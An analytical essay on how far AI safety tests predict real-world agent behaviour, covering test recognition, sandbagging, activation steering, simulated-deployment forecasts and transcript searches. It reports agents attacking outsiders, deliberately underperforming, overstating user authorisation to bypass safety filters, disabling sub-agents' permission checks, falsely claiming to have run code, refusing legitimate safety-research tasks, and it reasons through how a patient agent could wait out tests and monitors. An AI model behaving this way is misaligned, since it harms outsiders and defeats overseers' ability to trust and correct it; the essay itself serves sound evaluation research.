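Suppose testers see no harmful action in 300 independent runs. If the agent's true rate of harmful action in tests were r per run, the chance of this result would be (1 − r)^300, which falls to 5% when r is about 1%. The testers can therefore put a 95% upper confidence limit of about 1% on the rate in tests. If the rate in real use is at most d higher than the rate in tests, the limit for real use is about 1% + d.

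| Best possible accuracy at recognising a test | d | Upper limit on the harmful rate in real use |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 1% |
| 60% | 0.2 | 21% |
| 75% | 0.5 | 51% |
| 95% | 0.9 | 91% |

Making the test more realistic would lower the limit for real use much more than adding runs would. After 3,000 clean runs, the limit for tests falls to 0.1%, but at 60% accuracy the limit for real use falls only from 21% to about 20%.

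The calculation no longer applies if the company retrains the model after the test. It also assumes that the runs are independent, and UK AISI's July runs were not entirely independent.

### Why 21% is a worst case

21% is the highest figure consistent with the evidence, and most agents would probably stay far below it. To reach it, an agent would have to misbehave at every opportunity that distinguishes real use from a test, and almost never in the tests. Whether an agent could do this depends on what reveals that it is being tested.

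Suppose that 20% of real sessions contain something that no test contains, and that the rest look just like tests. Then d is 0.2. An agent could misbehave in every session in that 20% without the testers seeing it. If it also misbehaved in up to 1% of the remaining sessions, it could misbehave in about 21% of all real sessions.

If instead 20% of tests contain an obvious giveaway and the rest look just like real use, d is again 0.2 and the best possible accuracy is still 60%. But an agent that behaves well only when it sees the giveaway would misbehave as often in the other 80% of tests as it does in real use, so the testers can catch it. After 300 clean runs, its rate of misbehaviour in real use could be at most about 1.25%.

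Occasional mistakes in a simulation therefore matter less than features of real use that the simulation never includes. Even if 83% of long tests contained a giveaway, the other 17% would still show how the agent behaves without one, and 300 runs without misbehaviour would put an upper limit of about 6% on its real misbehaviour rate.

Testers also don't know the best possible accuracy, only the accuracy of the classifiers they have tried. If a classifier is 60% accurate, d is at least 0.2, and the worst case is therefore at least 21%. Both could be higher, because a better classifier might find clues that the first one missed, and the agent itself might be that better classifier. For the same reason, d could be large even if a classifier does no better than guessing.

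Published results on recognising tests can't be used directly in the formula. The highest AUROC that Li and colleagues measured, 0.89, implies that d was at least 0.53 for their transcripts, though differences in writing style may account for some of this. On ordinary coding tasks, the best model in the study by Souly and colleagues correctly told a test from a real session 62% of the time, but it saw the two side by side, which is easier than judging one session alone. If no classifier could beat 62% in that comparison, d would be between about 0.13 and 0.24.

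### Four possible results

The formula covers how often an agent does something. Testers also want to know what the agent can do, and the strength of the evidence for that depends on the test result.

| Result | What it supports | Main reasons for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The agent succeeds at a dangerous task | It has the capability, at least under the test's conditions | A flaw in the task, or conditions easier than real ones |
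| The agent fails at a dangerous task | It may lack the capability | Missing tools, too little time, refusal, or deliberate underperformance |
| The agent misbehaves | It has a harmful tendency that some situations bring out | The rate may differ elsewhere, especially if the agent thought nothing was real |
| The agent does not misbehave | Frequent misconduct is unlikely in situations like the test | It may have recognised the test, misbehave rarely, or have lacked a real opportunity |

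Success is the clearest of the four, because even an agent that thinks its target is imaginary needs real skill to break into it.

Failures are much less informative than successes, and a capable agent may not fail often enough to show where its abilities end. METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before the model's release, hoping to quickly establish what it could not do. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's tests. It also made mistakes, such as misreading subtle instructions and, on a separate research task, focusing on the wrong measures of success.

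METR concluded that it could not use these tasks to set an upper limit on Mythos 5's capabilities and would need more hard tasks. It still thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks at a leading AI company. That judgement also drew on trends across earlier models and a little information from Anthropic.

### Failing on purpose

An agent might also fail a test on purpose to hide what it can do, for example if a high score would lead to tighter restrictions or retraining. Models can respond to such incentives. In Chaudhary's experiment, a persuasive warning made GPT-4o-mini fail almost all the arithmetic questions.

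To hide a capability completely, an agent has to fail on every attempt. Suppose an agent can always complete a task but deliberately fails nine times out of ten. It has a 72% chance of succeeding at least once in 12 attempts, and over 99% in 50. Testers who look for any success will probably find that the agent can do the task, but its average score will make it seem far weaker than it is.

An agent that does slightly worse work than it could is harder to detect. Souly and colleagues looked for this in their simulations of AI safety research, and an automated judge flagged a small share of the runs. People who reviewed flagged runs found that the models had given reasonable justifications for imperfect work. The researchers' best guess was that the models had occasionally misunderstood the scenario, but they couldn't completely rule out sabotage.

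The researchers had trouble adjusting the judge because they had no confirmed case of sabotage to work from. A judge adjusted without real examples may flag honest mistakes as sabotage and miss sabotage that is done carefully.

Some test failures are refusals. In these scenarios, when there was no user, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Opus 4.5 often used the tool for reporting that a task was complete without having attempted it. After a few automatic reminders to continue, they sometimes did the work. A score alone would count the first response as a failure, even though the model was able to do the task and had openly objected to it.

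Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) separately discusses "diffuse sandbagging", which is underperformance spread over many pieces of work rather than concentrated in one decisive failure. It argues that existing safeguards would probably prevent this from causing catastrophic harm. Capability tests can do little to support that argument, since an agent could complete every test task and still do slightly worse work elsewhere.

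### Misconduct in a simulation

The formula gives a lower limit on the real rate as well as an upper one. If an agent attacks outsiders in 60% of tests and d is 0.2, it would attack in at least 40% of the corresponding real situations. If d is 0.9, the real rate could be zero, so a developer could argue that its agent attacked only because it had correctly recognised a simulation.

Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat misconduct as important evidence of an alignment failure, even when the model says its surroundings are simulated. Mythos 5 said this while attacking a real person in July, and some models also say it in ordinary use. To dismiss the misconduct, a developer would need evidence that the agent stops when the people are real, but in the experiments on belief, Mythos 5 often continued.

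This recommendation is sound, but the rate of misconduct in a simulation is not a forecast of the rate outside it. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of UK AISI's simulated exercises, but took any action against outsiders in only 21% of runs in the institute's July tests. The simulated exercises all started from a record of failed attempts, which may have pushed the model towards forbidden methods. They reproduced the kind of misconduct that occurred in July well, but not necessarily its frequency.

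A faulty test environment doesn't fully explain an agent's misconduct either. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports a critic's complaint that Anthropic had told Congress its own incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", a view the company later withdrew. An open connection explains how an agent could reach a stranger's computer, but not why one agent broke in and another stopped.

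### A clean record

Souly and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage by any of the four models they tested, despite a serious attempt to provoke it. Their scenarios combined different research goals and methods, and in some the model was helping to change or replace itself. In most scenarios, the auditor was instructed to convince the model that the task went against its interests without making it refuse.

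This result makes frequent sabotage in similar situations less likely, and the researchers describe it as initial evidence against such a tendency. They also warn that a model might sabotage research only when it was highly confident of not being caught, or only in response to a trigger they hadn't tested. UK AISI adds that a sophisticated model might wait until it was confident of success. The study would probably not have detected a model that behaved in any of these ways.

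Another result from the same study did carry over to real use. Sonnet 4.5 had often refused to help with safety research in the simulations, and it also refused a real request to format the descriptions of the test scenarios. In a second case, a researcher wanted help editing transcripts so that models would say they were in real use even during a test. Sonnet 4.5 agreed only after the researcher explained why the work mattered, and the early Opus 4.5 refused even then.

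These are only two anecdotes, but they illustrate when a test is most likely to be a good guide to behaviour outside it. Unlike a model attempting sabotage, which has to go unnoticed to succeed, these models refused openly and gave their reasons, so they had nothing to gain from behaving differently under observation.

### The opportunity that a safe test cannot contain

A safe test can't give an agent a real opportunity to do harm, such as a working connection to a power station's controls. An agent that misbehaved only when it had a real opportunity would therefore pass every safe test, and its test record would be the same as a harmless agent's.

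More testing of the same kind can't distinguish a harmless agent from one that is waiting for a real opportunity to misbehave. Suppose that, before testing, there is an 80% chance that an agent is harmless, a 10% chance that it misbehaves in 2% of all runs, and a 10% chance that it is waiting. After 300 clean runs, the second possibility has almost disappeared, the chance that the agent is harmless has risen to about 89%, and the chance that it is waiting has risen to about 11%.

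An agent can wait for a real opportunity to misbehave without remembering anything from one run to the next. Each new copy only has to behave well whenever an opportunity looks as if it might be fake. But the agent can respond only to what it observes. If a fake opportunity looks exactly like a real one, the agent must misbehave either in both, which lets the testers catch it, or in neither.

Testers can make it harder for an AI system to behave well in tests while waiting for a real opportunity to cause harm. Suppose a system will have ten real opportunities to cause a catastrophe over its working life, and testers have shown it 1,000 convincing imitations. When it meets something that looks like an opportunity, the chance that it is real is only about 1%. A patient agent would need strong further evidence before acting, and the more evidence it requires, the more real opportunities it will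 miss.

This strategy works only if the imitations are convincing. Testers can copy a login page or a password file fairly easily, but it is much harder to imitate a change in the outside world that many independent sources would report. An agent that waited for such evidence could still tell a test from real use. Real use would then contain something that tests never do, as in the example that allowed a 21% rate.

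A good reply to this argument, at least for present agents, is that they have shown little patience. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face mostly to learn how a test was scored, and left tens of thousands of messages on a system that OpenAI could inspect. Mythos 5 used fake identities in public to try to capture a flag. An agent waiting for a valuable opportunity would be foolish to risk exposure for so little.

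Anthropic reached a similar view of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4, by other means. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) were moderately confident that the model had no consistent dangerous goals and could not reliably carry out complex sabotage undetected. Reviewers at Anthropic and METR accepted their risk assessment but questioned parts of the evidence. Opus 4 was much less capable than today's models.

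The reply relies on agents that misbehaved where people could see them, which weakens it. An agent waiting for a better chance to misbehave would have a clean record. Claude Opus 5.5 delivered no malicious code in 300 of UK AISI's simulated exercises, and nothing suggests that it is waiting in this way. But its clean record can't rule this out, and it suspected more often than Mythos 5 did that its conduct was being tested.

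### What METR was willing to conclude

In its August report, Anthropic used evidence of this kind to reach an overall judgement about its models. It distinguishes pervasive misalignment, which would affect a model's behaviour broadly, from context-dependent misalignment, which would appear only in certain situations. Anthropic claims that severe pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" to have gone unnoticed, but for the context-dependent kind it claims only that the expected harm is low. The second claim is rightly more cautious, because tests are much better at detecting a problem that shows up everywhere.

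The report bases its case against hidden pervasive misalignment on tests, experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to produce bad behaviour, and a review of how Anthropic trained the models in question. It lists several limitations, including that models may be better than Anthropic believes at acting covertly, that they may recognise tests more often than it believes, and that their abilities and tendencies may change suddenly as they grow.

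In October, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this part of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July. They based this conclusion mainly on the models' limited capabilities, rather than on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training.

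They would not say that the models were well aligned. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

A test provides little reassurance if it would give the same result whether or not the model was dangerous. METR (2026) raised a similar concern in March when it reviewed Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6. Its main disagreement with the report was about how likely the alignment assessment was to detect a problem, since the model's awareness of being tested might have hidden one.

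METR's reason for accepting that the risk was low will also weaken as models improve. An agent too weak to cause a catastrophe is safe whatever its intentions, but once it is strong enough, its safety depends on whether its behaviour or the safeguards around it can be trusted. The reviewers found those parts of Anthropic's case the least convincing.

The October review was fairly brief, and Jurkovic and colleagues relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages but did neither. The reviewers made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments and did not alter their conclusions.

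METR had much more access for a separate assessment of how far Anthropic's models could speed up AI research. Anthropic gave it a private version of the August report and a lot of other non-public data. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

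## Evidence from a model's internals and from real use

Researchers who doubt that a model's good behaviour in a test will carry over to real use can look for other evidence by reading or altering the model's activations, building tests from records of real use, and searching old transcripts for misconduct that nobody noticed. They can do most of this without loosening the sandbox's restrictions. A riskier option is to let agents act on real systems in small steps while somebody watches.

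### Making a model less aware of tests

If a model behaves well only because it recognises a test, it should behave worse when researchers stop it from recognising one. They can try to do this with activation steering, which changes the model's activations while it runs.

They first need a direction in activation space that corresponds to being tested, like the one Heidari and colleagues calculated from pairs of prompts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 describes three more directions, for being tested in a simulated conversation, having one's output monitored, and behaving differently when nobody is watching.

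The researchers then add some amount of this direction to the activations, or subtract it. Heidari and colleagues used this formula:

a′ = a + α · m · v̂

Here a is the original activation, v̂ is the direction scaled to length 1, m is the average size of the model's activations, and α sets the strength. In their set-up, a positive α makes the activations more like those from a conversation with a real user, and a negative α makes them more like those from a conversation with an evaluator.

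A negative α raised the models' average score for mentioning tests by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a 0-to-3 scale. A positive α didn't reliably lower the score, which was already close to zero. Too strong a push also breaks the model. Qwen3-32B, for example, returned empty answers at some settings.

Anthropic has tried steering on much more capable models. In 2025, it found internal patterns in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that became active when the model read emails designed to provoke it into blackmail. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* reports that suppressing these patterns made the model mention tests much less often and, in some cases, misbehave more. Even then, it was at least as well aligned as earlier Claude models.

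Anthropic ran a similar experiment on Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. Two summaries of the results, *Evaluation Awareness* and *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*, both report that the altered model cooperated more with users trying to misuse it and with harmful instructions from developers. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, steering had little effect on deception, power-seeking or self-preservation, and the altered model still misbehaved less than unaltered versions of Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

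These results suggest that the two models behaved well partly, but not mainly, because they recognised tests. However, the altered models are not the ones people use. A direction that represents being monitored may also represent general caution, and a less cautious model would help with misuse whether or not it suspected a test. Mythos Preview's results are consistent with this, since the model became more compliant but hardly more deceptive.

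Researchers can check for such side effects by steering the model in an unrelated direction. Suppose a model cooperates with misuse in 2% of tests, and in 8% after researchers suppress its recognition of tests. If equally strong steering in a random direction raises the rate to 7%, most of the increase comes from disturbing the model rather than from hiding the test. Researchers can also give the altered model tasks from real sessions, where it would rarely suspect a test anyway. If it misbehaves more on those too, the steering has changed something besides its recognition of tests.

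A small effect is also hard to interpret. It may mean that recognising tests made little difference to the model's behaviour, or that the model still recognised them in a way the chosen direction doesn't capture.

### Reading a model's internal states

Researchers can also try to interpret the activations without changing them. Anthropic used two tools to do this on the transcripts of its incidents. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) turns the activations at one token into a paragraph that describes them. The template lens measures how closely a token's activations resemble the average activations just before a particular word, such as "perhaps".

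Anthropic investigated whether Claude Mythos 5 had unstated doubts that its environment was simulated when it uploaded its malicious package to PyPI. The model's reasoning referred to a simulated environment at 234 of its actions, and at 44 of these (19%) the NLA's description indicated that the environment was real. The template lens found traces of words such as "probably" at 11.6% of the token positions in sentences describing the environment as simulated, compared with 8.2% in similar text.

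Anthropic regards this as weak evidence, and caution is warranted because NLAs sometimes make things up and the word "real" is ambiguous. In one description, a "real" payment page had loaded, which could mean that the page belonged to the actual payment company or just that it worked.

The NLA's descriptions also showed signs of rationalisation in 103 of the 2,430 answers (4%) in which Mythos 5 called its actions harmless and its surroundings simulated. One described the model as "building a justification for continuing". But the model was writing an argument for continuing at the time, so the description may only be a summary of the text.

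The results for Anthropic's internal research model were no clearer. Anthropic asked it 300 times whether it would go ahead if it were certain that its target was real. It answered 225 times that it would not, but in 210 of those cases it continued the task, usually after arguing that the target was simulated. The NLA's output showed consistent signs of rationalisation in 10 of the 210, and no reliable signs in answers where the model accepted that the target was real and stopped.

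If Anthropic used the 15 remaining answers for its comparison, the comparison proves little. Even if rationalisation were just as common in those, there would be a 48% chance of finding none in so small a sample. The 210 answers are more informative than the readings, because in them the model states a rule and then finds a reason why it didn't apply.

Internal readings are most useful when researchers can check them against something else. In a coding session described in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the model wrote that one version of a game program had won decisively "in my runs". The NLA indicated that the model had never run the program, and the transcript confirmed this by showing that the model had no tool for running code.

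Anthropic found this case by having another Claude model use an NLA to look for differences between what Mythos 5.1 said and what its activations suggested. In some transcripts, Mythos 5.1 seemed to recognise a test, never mentioned it, and behaved well. In others, it seemed to think, without saying so, that the environment was fake, but took an unauthorised action anyway.

We cannot tell from this analysis how common either pattern is. Anthropic's monitoring had already flagged most of the transcripts as concerning, and all the activations came from an early version of the model. Anthropic trusts these tools less than a model's written reasoning and its answers to questions, because researchers have less experience interpreting the tools' output.

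### Tests built from records of real use

Developers can make a test harder to recognise by starting from conversations that really took place. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI does this:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model and remove details that identify the users.
2. Cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages.
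3. Have the new model write the next reply.
4. Count how often the replies contain each known kind of misbehaviour, and look for new kinds.
5. After releasing the model, count the same things in real conversations and compare.

Step 5 is an important advantage of the method because it lets developers find out how wrong their forecasts were. Williams and colleagues checked theirs against several releases of OpenAI's GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million conversations. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. If the true rate was 10 per 100,000 messages, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 7 per 100,000.

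The method was best at predicting large changes. When the rate of a kind of misbehaviour rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the method predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's existing tests, which use deliberately difficult prompts, did so in 7. But for GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues could not show that their forecasts were more accurate overall than assuming each rate would stay the same as the previous model's.

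Some forecasts were far off. GPT-5.4 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 messages, but the actual rate was 35.2. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real software, which better engineering could reduce.

The simulated conversations were also hard to recognise as tests. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of them as tests, and it mislabelled 5.4% of real conversations the same way. It correctly labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each group of conventional tests. The similar rates for simulated and real conversations are encouraging, but they come from a single classifier.

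Agents are harder to test this way because their next step depends on things outside the conversation, such as files and websites. Williams and colleagues rejected connecting an unreleased model to live systems because it could cause the harm they were trying to predict. Instead, they used 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff and had a second model imitate the results of the agent's commands.

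The imitation was poor when the model had little information. When another model had to pick the real session from a pair, it chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the imitating model the original session, a copy of the code from that time, examples of past results, and read-only access to network services. This raised the figure to 49.5%, about what guessing would produce.

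Read-only access stops the simulation from changing the services, but its requests still leave the sandbox, so the test is not fully contained.

Anthropic's results support the same conclusion. Sonnet 5 could tell wholly invented conversations from real ones but had more trouble recognizing tests Anthropic derived from real coding sessions. The size of the difference depended on how Anthropic measured recognition.

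Records of real use are least helpful for rare and dangerous situations. OpenAI says its method can't be expected to measure misbehaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. If a catastrophic failure happened once in ten million conversations, a sample of one million would have only about a 10% chance of including an example. A larger sample helps with rare failures, but not with failures that depend on abilities or tools the previous model never had.

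The forecasts for ChatGPT also covered only one reply per conversation, while the summer's incidents involved long runs. Hardly any ordinary user gives a model an impossible hacking task with its filters off, so a test built from typical conversations would probably have missed all of those incidents.

Most outside testers can't use the method in full, because only developers have recent private conversations. Williams and colleagues therefore tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, still accurate enough for a rough independent check.

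### Searching old transcripts

Past transcripts can also reveal misconduct directly. The agent has already acted, so researchers don't have to guess how a simulation would compare with reality, but they do have to find the right transcript.

Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but mistakenly left out the set of runs that contained its fourth incident. The company had an AI agent do much of the searching because it wanted to publish quickly.

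Anthropic's second search was much broader. It covered about 481 million transcripts, including training runs, tests unrelated to hacking, and the logs of agents that other agents had started. The search found all four known incidents again, which is some evidence that it works. But four successes out of four would give 95% confidence only that it catches at least 47% of similar incidents. Even that overstates the evidence, because Anthropic knew about the four when it designed the search. A model's statement that its surroundings are simulated can also mislead an automated reviewer. Because Claude reviewed only transcripts with signs of internet access, the search could miss misconduct that stayed inside the company's own systems.

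Companies also monitor how their own staff use new models. Anthropic found rare cases in which Mythos 5.1 worked around safety filters or faulty permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. Very rarely, it started other agents with their permission checks turned off. It did these things to finish the user's task, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs.

An agent may produce hundreds of outputs during one task, so a low rate per output can mean a much higher rate per task. If a task takes 500 outputs and the cases are spread evenly, a rate of 0.01% per output would affect about 5% of tasks. The true share could be much lower if the cases cluster in a few tasks, or higher if the monitors miss some.

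METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the worst ones. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* says METR had already documented 44 incidents across four companies in May 2026. METR wants investigators to have complete transcripts, interviews with staff, and the ability to run the models involved. It also wants them to be able to search the training data for similar behaviour, and ideally to retrain a model without some of that data to see what changes.

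Anthropic has agreed to much of this for METR's investigation of Anthropic's own incidents. METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may share confidential information with it. The agreement runs for eight weeks at first and can be extended. At OpenAI, METR had only six days and a fixed set of dates.

Better access would help investigators explain what happened, but a search can find only what agents have already had the chance to do.

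### Real access under supervision

Some researchers may conclude that the remaining questions need to be tested in real conditions. An agent on the real internet could still claim that its surroundings were simulated, but it would be wrong, and testers could see how it treats real strangers. They could limit the danger by widening its access in stages. The agent might at first only read a few public websites, then post on sites whose owners had agreed, and gain wider access only if it had behaved well. A live monitor would block any harmful action before it took effect.

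A blocked attack is almost as informative as a successful one, because the agent has already chosen to attack. Testers who want to know how a released model will behave could also leave the usual safety filters on, since they will be on for users too. Anthropic and OpenAI already do something similar when they release some models to selected partners first, a practice reported in Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*.

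The plan depends heavily on the monitor. If an agent tried to harm an outsider in 1% of 10,000 runs and the monitor blocked 99% of the attempts, about one attempt would still get through. If the agent tried in 21% of runs, the share in which Mythos 5 acted against outsiders in July, about 21 attempts would get through.

Real monitors may do much worse than 99%. Anthropic reports that its new blocking monitors reliably catch the behaviour seen in its incidents, but it built them after those incidents. It also tested the more general safety check in its programming tool, Claude Code. That check would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal research model's, perhaps because that run looked so much like an ordinary exercise.

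Supervision also affects what testers can learn. Giving an agent real access makes any belief that it is in a simulation false, but doesn't remove evaluation awareness. An agent that notices a monitor blocking its actions has good reason to think someone is judging its conduct, and may behave better as a result. Testers would then see how it treats real people while observed, which may differ from how it treats them otherwise.

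The main objection is that a few outsiders bear the risk without having agreed to it, even though the knowledge may benefit everyone. The open-source maintainer whom Mythos 5 tried to deceive in July had not volunteered for an experiment, and neither had the companies that Anthropic's agents broke into. MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026) reports UK AISI's warning that agents in research settings can cause harm even when nobody is trying to misuse them.

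Testers could ask for consent, and a company might agree to be a possible target without the agent being told that it had agreed. But the company can't consent for its customers, and testers can't ask anyone they don't expect the agent to reach, such as the security company that installed Mythos 5's package.

A safer version would have consenting volunteers play the maintainers of a project on a sealed network, so that the agent dealt with real people instead of another model imitating them. This would remove some of the clues that a model wrote the messages. It would also be expensive, and the agent could still conclude, with some justification, that the volunteers were acting.

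### The case for waiting

Another answer is to delay some experiments until containment and alignment have improved. This follows from the case for pacing, which means slowing the development of the most advanced AI so that safety research can keep up. Anthropic supports pacing partly because nobody yet knows how to build tests that reliably represent a model's behaviour in real use. An experiment that is too dangerous now might be acceptable later, with better monitors and a more trustworthy model, but harm to an outsider may be impossible to undo.

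Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, and OpenAI committed to a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful behaviour. Axios points out that neither company is stopping altogether. Anthropic resumed most of its training after adding new safeguards.

Waiting also has drawbacks. Anthropic expects tests to become harder as models get better at recognising them and evading monitors, so a delay helps only if safety research advances faster than the models do. If companies postpone the risky experiments but release their models anyway, they are in effect testing the models on the public, with the filters on but with far more users and less supervision.

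The argument for waiting is therefore much stronger if releases wait as well. A company that holds back alone may fall behind competitors that don't, which is why Anthropic wants a system of coordinated pacing that others can verify. Until such a system exists, there is a reasonable case for some supervised tests on real systems with the usual filters on, since the same model will soon interact with strangers in ordinary use. Giving an agent open access to strangers with its filters off is much harder to justify, because it exposes them to a danger that an ordinary release would not.
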